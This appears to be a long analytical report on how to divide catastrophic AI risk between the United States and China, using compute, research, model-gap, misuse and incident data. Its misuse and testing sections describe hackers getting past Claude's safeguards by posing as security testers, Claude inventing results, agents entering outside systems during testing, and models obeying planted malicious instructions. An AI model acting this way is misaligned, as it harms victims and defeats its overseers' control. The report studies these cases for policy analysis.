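Each of these countries can do something different about the site. The Emirates can inspect the building or cut off its power. The United States can order the owner to drop a customer. India can regulate the firm that decides what to train and how carefully to test it. Taiwan and the Netherlands can refuse to supply future data centres, but they can't take back the chips already in this one.

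For loss of control, compute is best counted by the user's country, because the user makes the decisions that create the danger. The owner's and host countries belong in a separate column because they could have stopped it. For verifying a treaty, the compute's location matters more, because inspectors need to know which government can let them in.

An American export rule from early 2025, since withdrawn, limited countries such as Saudi Arabia and Switzerland to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that a country could get around the limit by working with American cloud companies that the US government had vetted. The United States in effect treated chips abroad as less of a concern if an American company owned them.

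Companies already commonly rent chips across borders. Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to a second Carnegie Endowment publication, from May 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. These rentals were legal under American law at the time. A count by location would include the chips Tencent rents in Japan's total rather than China's.

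Nobody knows how large such rentals are overall, which is the main drawback of counting compute by use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (Cassia King, 2026) estimates that about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are commercially available to rent, which is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could be renting. It suggests that rentals could raise China's compute by more than 60%.

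Only 32 countries host data centres suitable for advanced AI work, and American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of those that other organisations use, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Counting compute by location therefore credits some countries with compute that foreign companies run.

### Total stock, largest cluster and training compute

A country's total stock of compute is best suited to measuring its contribution to gradual loss of human influence, because that risk depends on how much work AI systems do across a whole economy. Even for this risk, counting operations gives only a rough measure. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, because running agents also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data.

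A country's largest cluster is a better guide to loss-of-control risk, because training a frontier model takes many chips working together. By this measure the gap between the two countries looks wider. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a ranking by largest cluster goes out of date quickly.

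But the size of the largest cluster limits training less than it seems to. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the biggest company clusters had about ten times the computing power that the largest final training runs needed. If that is still true, a site with 7% of the record cluster's computing power could do such a run in about one and a half times as long, provided its chips performed as advertised. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also trained models across several sites, so the size of any one site matters less.

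Of the three measures, compute used to train frontier models is the closest to loss of control. The United States and China account for nearly all of it in a chart by Dror Poleg. The chart uses Epoch AI's database of notable models and splits the compute for each multinational model equally among the countries involved. But the measure misses a lot of dangerous work. Final training runs account for only a minority of the compute that companies use for research and development (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*), and an experiment that never becomes a product could also go wrong.

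None of the three measures suits misuse or war very well. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models can have dangerous capabilities without using much compute, and cite military applications as an example of small-scale use that could pose major risks.

### Secrecy, smuggling and undeclared clusters

Chinese owners of large computers have had reason to say little about them since the late 2010s, when announcing a new one often led to American sanctions. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers. Because of this secrecy, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound. American companies are also secretive, for commercial reasons, so public data undercount compute in both countries.

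An odd jump in the data can be a sign of poor coverage. Pilz and colleagues found that China's share of their sample rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022 and then fell to 15%. They could not tell whether the rise was real. Satellite images and building permits help because they do not depend on what owners announce. Epoch AI's data centre project uses both, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

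Simple division shows that some published figures are impossible. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States the equivalent of 39.7 million H100s, about twice as many as the whole world had. A chart from Voronoi (2025) gives the United Arab Emirates the equivalent of 23 million H100s from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be as powerful as 122 H100s, but Nvidia's B200 is only as powerful as about two and a half.

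Other figures start out sound but change as people repeat them. Epoch AI, the source of the famous 75% figure, wrote that the United States "contains" about 75% of the computing power of GPU clusters, as of May 2025. By November 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) had stated that the United States "controls" 75% of global AI compute. The Blueprint's chart of the global distribution adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the world's stock, so it must show only a sample. A reader can check any national share by asking what total it implies and whether the source counts location, ownership or use.

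Counts based on legal sales understate China's share because they miss smuggled chips. Smuggling sometimes shows up in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and press investigations, went missing outside China, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other starts with the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each one sells. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection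 rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

China had legally obtained or made roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the smuggled chips brings its share of the world's 20 million to about 9%, or 7% to 14% across the interval. Counting chips it rents abroad would raise the share further.

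## Measuring research output and frontier models by country

The leading country in AI output depends on whether papers, patents or finished models are counted. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the United States produces more of the top models and the more influential patents, while China leads in the number of papers, citations and patents.

The table uses Stanford HAI's latest figures, except for the private investment figures, which come from The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The last column is the American share of the two countries' combined total.

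| Measure | Period | United States | China | US share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted | 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 14% |
| AI papers | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 29% |
| Citations to AI papers | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 38% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers | 2024 | 46 | 41 | 53% |
| Notable models | 2025 | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Citations to AI patents | 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% | 64% |
| Private AI investment | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 96% |

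Dividing the risk between the two countries by patents would give the United States 14% of it, and dividing by private investment would give it 96%.

The paper counts are uncertain because the country is unknown for 39% of the papers. That share jumped in 2024, probably because the records changed, so small year-to-year changes mean little. If the papers with no known country were distributed like the others, China's share would be about 29% and the American share about 12%. The index also covers only papers in English, which probably understates China's total.

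Among the 100 most-cited papers, the American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Hong Kong, counted separately, had 15. China and Hong Kong together would have 56, more than the United States, if none of those 15 papers had an author from mainland China, but only 41 if all of them did.

Patents show the sharpest reversal between counts and citations. China has six times as many AI patent grants as the United States, but later patents cite American ones more. About 44% of Chinese AI patents have never been cited, against 19% of American ones. Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence, because patent offices and inventors in all countries favour domestic patents. Many AI patents have little to do with catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI's examples include a Chinese system for allocating computing resources in a cluster and an American one that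 forecasts natural hazards.

Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. The company with the most models on the list does not necessarily have the best one. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, yet Anthropic had the top-scoring model in March 2026. Figures for private investment leave out government money and what established companies spend from their own revenue.

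Data on researchers are the hardest to compare. Stanford HAI reports about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. The firm that supplied the data does not cover China, so these figures can't show whether the United States has more researchers than China. Other counts go by where researchers trained, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. In Wasil and Durgin's 2022 figures, 26% of top researchers came from China, so the share depends heavily on who counts as "top".

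### Volume or frontier position

Counts of patents and papers measure how much AI work a country does. Frontier position measures how close its best model comes to the most capable one in the world. The choice between these two measures matters more than improvements to either.

If the danger is loss of control of the most capable systems, one model may matter more than thousands of ordinary papers. China published roughly 46,000 AI papers in 2024. Only about 13% of the world's AI papers that year dealt with generative AI, the kind behind today's leading models, while nearly half dealt with computer vision. Universities wrote 68% of the papers whose authors' employers are known and companies wrote 11%, but companies produced 92% of notable models. Paper counts therefore mostly measure the work of universities, although companies are the ones that could lose control of a frontier model.

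Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many of the strengths people cite as signs of China catching up are not critical to frontier progress, and that people often mistake resources for useful capabilities.

Volume matters more for misuse, which is closer to the weakest-link rule. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If Gul is right, getting every capable developer to take precautions would require a government to supervise more companies in China than in the United States, even though the most capable models are American.

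### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single capability index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

More recent estimates are similar. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, late November 2026) and *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (ChinaTalk, December 2026) both give six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half. These estimates are probably not independent, since Ahmed's range comes from Epoch AI.

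Estimates of the gap in percent vary far more. Stanford HAI found the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%. On another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Ahmed reports 65 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 28% lower. A percentage depends on the test's scale, and a few points near the top may represent a large difference in ability.

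An easy test can completely hide a gap in capability between models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in a Mexican newspaper, claims that Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model in July. The magazine also had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most scored 100% for working correctly. The test showed a difference in price, $11.91 for Kimi K3 against $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5, but it can't show which model is more capable at tasks that most models fail.

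A gap measured in months is easier to interpret, but it also depends on how the gap is defined, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models score 50 in January, 54 in May and 60 in September, when a Chinese model scores 52. The Chinese model is eight months behind if it is compared with the January model, which it has passed, and four months behind if it is compared with the May model, which it has not reached. A line drawn through the American scores reaches 52 in March, which puts the Chinese model six months behind. The blogger prefers this last method.

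Turning a gap in months into a share of risk requires an assumption about how fast danger grows with capability. Take only each country's best model, and suppose that a model's danger doubles with every *h* months of progress at the frontier. A model that trails by *g* months then has

2^(−*g*/*h*)

times the danger of the leading one. With a gap of seven months, the American share of the two countries' risk is 55% if danger doubles every two years, 69% if it doubles every six months and 92% if it doubles every two months. Nobody knows *h*, and the formula ignores how carefully each developer handles its model. But it shows that people who agree on the capability gap can still disagree widely about the shares.

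The gap between closed and open-weight models is a separate measurement. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The difference was 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Ahmed cites an estimate of three to six months from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The four-month figure covers only 2026, so it isn't comparable with the seven-month average since 2023.

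An American company that advances the frontier with a closed model may therefore have only a few months before anyone can download a comparable one. These figures cover only public models, so if American companies keep their newest models private for longer, their real lead is larger than measured.

### Is Chinese AI advanced enough to be dangerous?

Eric Xu of Huawei raised this question at the company's conference in Shanghai in September 2026 (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, in The Standard). He said American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how capable their models are, and that they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He concluded that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, while balancing development against risk.

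Xu has some independent support. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, quotes Qian, then at the Oxford China Policy Lab, as saying that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. The consistent gap in capability also supports Xu. If a danger appears only above some level of capability, the first country to reach that level creates all of that danger until another catches up.

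However, Xu was speaking about what developers perceive, and a developer that tests less will find fewer problems. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced models, so it would benefit if Chinese developers sped up. That incentive may be weak at the moment, since Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet domestic demand. His remark also came during a debate about whether to slow down. In *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, the French version of the Reuters report, Hall, Pan and Baptista describe Chinese researchers and state media arguing that a slowdown would protect the American lead.

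In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke gives several reasons to think that Chinese developers may be advanced enough to face these risks. Besides the loophole that Kimi K3 exploited, she cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warns that the behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can be "untrustworthy". She thinks Chinese companies are investing significantly more in agents. In September the Chinese government published a safety framework that raises the question of whether self-accelerating AI could escape human control. Thorbecke also notes Qian's argument that China is further along in using AI to improve AI than many in the West realise, partly because its researchers use different terms for it.

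The length of the period matters more than any of these examples. Over the next month, a lag of seven months could mean that nearly all of a new danger comes from the United States. But the same lag is only about an eighth of the Delphi panel's five-year horizon, and Chinese developers would have models as capable as today's American ones for most of that time. Xu's remark, if true, supports giving the United States a larger share of the risk today, but it's a poor reason to give China a small share over five years, and following his advice would shorten the lag.

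### Work that several countries produce together

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Models built on it in any country therefore depend partly on American work. Under the replacement baseline, the American contribution is only how much sooner later models arrived because of the transformer, which is hard to estimate for a single paper.

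ChinaTalk has tried to estimate how much American AI as a whole helps Chinese developers. They can copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, read about promising techniques and train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. If that is right, a risk function that measures how dangerous China would be on its own should use a country about seven months less advanced than the real one. The estimate assumes that nobody in China would have replaced the missing help, which is difficult to test.

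Researchers who train in one country and work in another raise a similar problem. Counting them where they work suits attributing loss-of-control risk, for the same reason that compute is best counted by its user's country. Counting them where they trained better indicates where future ability will come from. The two counts may be converging, since Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and 80,000 Hours says that more and more of China's researchers are staying there.

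Co-authored papers are easier to handle, since the only question is how to count them. Stanford HAI uses full counting, so a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China counts once for each country. Fractional counting would give the United States two thirds of the paper and China one third. Full counting resembles the removal rule because it treats each country's part as indispensable, and its totals can exceed 100% for the same reason. Stanford HAI's counts for the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 add up to 155 across the ten countries and territories it lists. Fractional shares always add up to 100%, but they assume that every author contributed equally.

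Models built on foreign work are the hardest to assign to a country. In late 2023 Yi-34B, from the Chinese startup 01.AI, topped an international ranking of open models. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from MERICS, a German research institute on China, records a controversy over how 01.AI had credited the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. A developer that reuses an architecture still has to train its own model, while one that starts from downloaded weights also inherits the training. Counting models by the final developer's country treats both cases the same.

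One could instead credit each country with the capability it added. Suppose a model from country A scores 50 on some test, and a developer in country B downloads it and improves its score to 55. A then gets 50 points and B gets 5. But if models become dangerous at 53, A's model was harmless until B improved it. If they become dangerous at 45, A's model was already dangerous. Dividing credit for a derived model therefore requires knowing the score at which models become dangerous, which the test does not measure.

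### Research that lowers the risk

Some research reduces risk, but all the measures so far treat research as adding to it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts safety papers separately. Between 2019 and 2024, 21% of the world's AI safety papers had at least one author from the United States, 12% from China, 5% from Germany and 4% from the United Kingdom. Among highly cited safety papers, the shares were 30% for the United States, 16% for China and 6% for the United Kingdom. China's annual output of safety papers grew by 365% over the period, and American output by 66%.

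The United States therefore has about 64% of the two countries' combined safety papers but only 29% of their AI papers overall. The periods and databases differ, but ETO also finds that Chinese authors are less common in safety research than in AI research as a whole. ETO's count excludes articles published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private.

ETO's shares also depend on how it defines safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, uses a very broad definition, which a machine-learning model applies to hundreds of millions of articles, sometimes wrongly. By that definition, safety made up about 2% of AI research. The ten companies with the most safety papers include Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of the research counted as safety probably concerns the reliability of ordinary products.

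The same organisation's figures changed a lot between editions. In the earlier edition, 30% of about 45,000 safety papers had American authors, or roughly 13,500. The newer edition covers a period that starts and ends one year later, but it includes only 11,829 American papers. American output was growing, so the one-year shift can't explain the drop. Most of it must come from a change in the data or the classification, so the American share could move by nine points without researchers doing anything differently.

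Another count puts China ahead of the United States. Stanford HAI counts papers on responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy, at selected conferences. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports 812 from China and 394 from the United States in 2025, compared with 322 and 788 a year earlier. CIW sees a structural shift in Chinese research, but the American count halved in one year, which suggests that the sample also changed. Papers on topics such as bias in hiring are useful but have little bearing on extinction risk.

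Research that improves both safety and capability is hard to classify, however good the classifier is. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces the chance that it does something its makers did not want. It also makes the model more useful, so companies sell it more widely and have more money to build the next one. Other research lowers risk but reduces capability, and Stanford HAI reports that gains in safety can reduce accuracy. These papers are easy to classify as safety research. But companies have the strongest incentive to fund safety research that also improves their products, which is the hardest kind to classify.

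## Measuring deployment, misuse and incidents by country

A model's danger also depends on who runs it and what they use it for. A country can be the home of the developer, the place where the model runs, or the home of the person who misuses it, and each role gives its government different powers. The developer's home country can set rules for testing and release, and the misuser's home country can investigate and prosecute.

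According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), a customer used Anthropic's model Claude to build a platform in Mali that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the customer was a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic, an American company, banned the account, which stopped Claude from helping to build the platform. But the finished platform ran on other models on site, so only someone in Mali could switch it off.

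### Where people use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, came 21st with 31.3%, and China was not in the top 25.

China's share of AI use looks much larger when measured by the number of users than by the rate of use. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies earlier Microsoft usage rates, 15.4% for China and 26.3% for the United States, to each country's working-age population. That gives about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. China has 72% of the two countries' combined users, but its rate is only 37% of the sum of the two rates. The number of users better indicates how many people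 could misuse a model, while the rate better indicates how far a society relies on AI.

Both figures are uncertain. Microsoft uses anonymised data on the use of its own software and adjusts for factors such as device market share and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Surveys of organisations give differing results. CSIS cites one from 2024 in which 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones used generative AI, and one from 2025 in which the two regions were almost level.

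User counts also do not measure how much work AI does. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as someone who runs a hundred agents all day. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose only from 15.1% to 17.8%. Over roughly the same period, monthly pull requests (proposed changes to software) associated with AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million. The second trend probably matters more for gradual loss of human influence, but Microsoft does not break it down by country.

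### Whose models people use

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Its use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and low in North America and Europe. The high figures for China and Russia are the least reliable, because Microsoft has limited data on Russia and parts of China.

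Chinese models have also come to dominate the open-weight market. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of open models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. China's share of new derivatives (models adapted from existing ones) rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months. These shares leave out closed models such as Claude and GPT, so they do not show that most of the world's AI use runs on Chinese models.

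The nationality of an adapted model is a matter of convention. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compared 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models, of which 189 were official releases. The other 1,792 were community adaptations, which the paper assigned to the country of the model they started from. A German student who retrains Alibaba's Qwen would therefore add to China's total. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) similarly counts a family of models as Chinese if its original developer has its headquarters in China. This is reasonable for tracing where a capability came from, but it doesn't show who removed a model's safeguards or trained it for a harmful purpose.

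Download counts grouped by the developer's country also don't measure where the models run. Airbnb, an American company, uses Qwen, a Chinese model, for customer service. CSIS points out that this makes comparisons of adoption misleading, because part of America's success in using AI depends on Chinese models.

Even the model name shown to users can be wrong. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers as Kimi's own. Anthropic says it counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the allegation is true, some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were using an American one.

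### Dividing one espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The hackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

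The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, but it sometimes invented results, so the hackers had to check its findings.

This was espionage, not a catastrophe, but a far more harmful attack could have the same structure. The table divides responsibility for the espionage between the American model and the Chinese hackers. The removal and Shapley figures rest on the assumption that the hackers would have broken into one organisation without Claude and broke into four with it. Claude would have broken into none without the hackers.

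| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the developer | 100% | 0% |
| Home of the hackers | 0% | 100% |
| Share of the tactical work | 80–90% | 10–20% |
| Removal contribution | 75% | 100% |
| Shapley share | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Counting by where the model ran is impossible because Anthropic's report does not give the location of the servers. Counting by victims would assign shares to countries only because they were hacked. Their share of the harm may matter for compensation, but it isn't a contribution to the risk, except perhaps where a government neglected its defences.

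The baseline matters as much as the rule. If the hackers could have used a Chinese open-weight model instead and broken into three organisations, the American model made a difference to only one of the four break-ins. Its removal contribution then falls to 25% and its Shapley share to 12.5%. Anthropic gives some reason to take this alternative seriously. It reports that the hackers relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and it thinks other frontier models would behave much as Claude did.

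China's share depends on an identification that outsiders can't check. Anthropic's report does not explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state, and a year later Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored. If the hackers were private criminals in China, the country's share would be the same, but its government's responsibility could be very different.

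Anthropic discovered the operation because Claude runs on servers that the company controls and can monitor. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably no record of the attack. Closed models are therefore probably overrepresented in published cases of misuse, and most of the best closed models are American.

### What published misuse cases can show

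Anthropic's later report covers misuse that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six cases involved software for conventional weapons, three of them in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. These counts don't show that China accounts for half of AI-assisted weapons work, because Anthropic selected the cases as the most notable and novel and says that they "aren't typical misuse". An earlier Anthropic analysis drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse alone in the year to March 2026, so the cases with a published country are a small and unrepresentative fraction of the misuse it stops.

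A count by country would leave out the cases that matter most for extinction risk, because they involve the kind of misuse that could kill the most people. Anthropic described five cases of research that could support biological weapons, and withheld the countries in all of them. It said that the people involved were working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

A "Chinese" case may also have nothing to do with the Chinese government. Anthropic traced attacks on about fifty organisations to two people it described as undergraduates in Hunan. Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, so if hackers in Russia mostly use DeepSeek, they will hardly appear in its figures, however many there are.

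### Incidents during testing

In 2026, four American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) each disclosed or confirmed that models had entered outside computer systems during testing. The best-known Chinese case is the Kimi K3 loophole, which, as Thorbecke notes, the American company Frontier Security reported. Counting companies gives the United States four and China one.

That is a small sample, and the cases differ in severity, since exploiting a loophole in a sealed environment is less serious than entering someone else's computers. Even if American and Chinese companies were equally likely to appear, a list of five would include at least four American companies about 19% of the time. The unit of counting is also arbitrary. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part in OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which could be counted as one incident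 or as hundreds.

Comparisons of incident counts between countries depend heavily on disclosure, because the number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the chance that an incident becomes public. If that chance were 80% in the United States and 10% in China, four recorded American incidents and one recorded Chinese incident would suggest about five real ones in the United States and ten in China. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

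Some of the difference between countries in recorded incidents probably reflects a real difference in how dangerous their models are. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, reports that American models are better than the Chinese model Kimi K3 at breaking into computers. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the most capable American models got to step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so Chinese developers already have a model that can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network if someone gives it initial access.

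Disclosure rules may explain another part. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specialises in China, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would each need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could notify each other. They would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to be reported. Without a common threshold, a company that reports every minor escape looks more dangerous than one that reports only disasters.

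Independent testing can bias the record in the other direction. Outsiders can look for faults in an open-weight model on their own computers, but they need a company's cooperation to study a closed model in the same depth. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which makes their faults easier for foreigners to find, but doesn't help them discover what happened inside a Chinese company before release.

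State control of the media probably keeps more AI incidents hidden in China than in the United States. An Anthropic researcher could resign and warn publicly that AI might kill everyone, and journalists could press the company about it. A Chinese employee who did the same would face greater risks. This difference doesn't show how many Chinese incidents are missing from the record.

Different data would help to tell these explanations apart:

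| If American companies have more recorded incidents because… | …one would expect |
|---|---|
| their models are more capable | similar Chinese incidents some months later, as Chinese models reach the same level |
| they disclose more | victims and outside investigators to name Chinese models much more often than Chinese developers do |
| outsiders test them more | the gap to shrink when one counts incidents per thousand test runs |
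| American journalists and staff can speak more freely | a large part of the American record, and little of the Chinese one, to come from the press and former employees |

Reports from victims are especially useful because they don't depend on the developer to disclose the incident. Australia, for example, announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A Chinese agent that got into the same portal would leave similar traces, though investigators might find it harder to identify the developer. A new legal duty to report incidents would also help measure underreporting. If recorded incidents in a country tripled in the month the duty began, while its models stayed the same, most of the earlier incidents had gone unreported.

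Until someone collects such data, the record is good evidence that American frontier models can enter outside systems without permission, but not that Chinese models do so less often. Calculating each country's share from it would penalize the companies most open about their mistakes.

### When a rival does the testing

Giving models from both countries the same tests avoids some of these problems. The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting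 around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

Later evaluations were more mixed. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, also Chinese and open-weight, refused most openly malicious hacking requests and that no publicly known attack hijacked it. But it never refused when testers asked it to build working exploits step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

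CAISI combines its tests using a method that examiners developed to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

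A model's overall capability score depends on how much weight each skill gets. CAISI gave mathematics as much weight as hacking in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, though hacking ability has much more to do with misuse. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American frontier overall but only about four months behind in hacking, judging by the release dates of the American models it matched. Estimates of a country's share of misuse risk should use the hacking gap.

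Comparing safeguards is harder, because the two countries' models reach users in different ways. CAISI tested the safeguards of American models as the public gets them, including any filters the companies run on their servers. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers rather than through Z.ai's service, and it acknowledges that results from the service might differ. This is the right test for misuse, since an attacker can download GLM-5.2 and remove its built-in refusals, but it is a less fair test of how careful Z.ai is with its own customers. Attackers can do the same to American open-weight models, so some of the apparent difference between countries is a difference between open and closed models. The 2025 evaluation included only one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

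The tester, CAISI, belongs to one of the rival governments. When NIST published the first DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI has since been renamed, and its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes evaluating "adversary" systems and helping ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A tester with that mandate might choose topics on which rivals do badly. For instance, the DeepSeek evaluation measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but NIST's summary mentions no matching test for American propaganda.

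There are reasons to trust much of the work anyway. CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. Other researchers can download the open-weight models and repeat the public tests, but not the private ones, on which V4 Pro did worse.

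Britain also took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, but it is an ally of the United States. The assessment was also limited, because the testers could run only some of their usual hacking tests and estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists ten members of the international network of government testers, and China is not one of them. The doubt about rival testers would be much smaller if a Chinese institute ran the same tests on the same models, including American ones, and the two sides published their results together.

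## Comparing countries fairly, with a trial calculation

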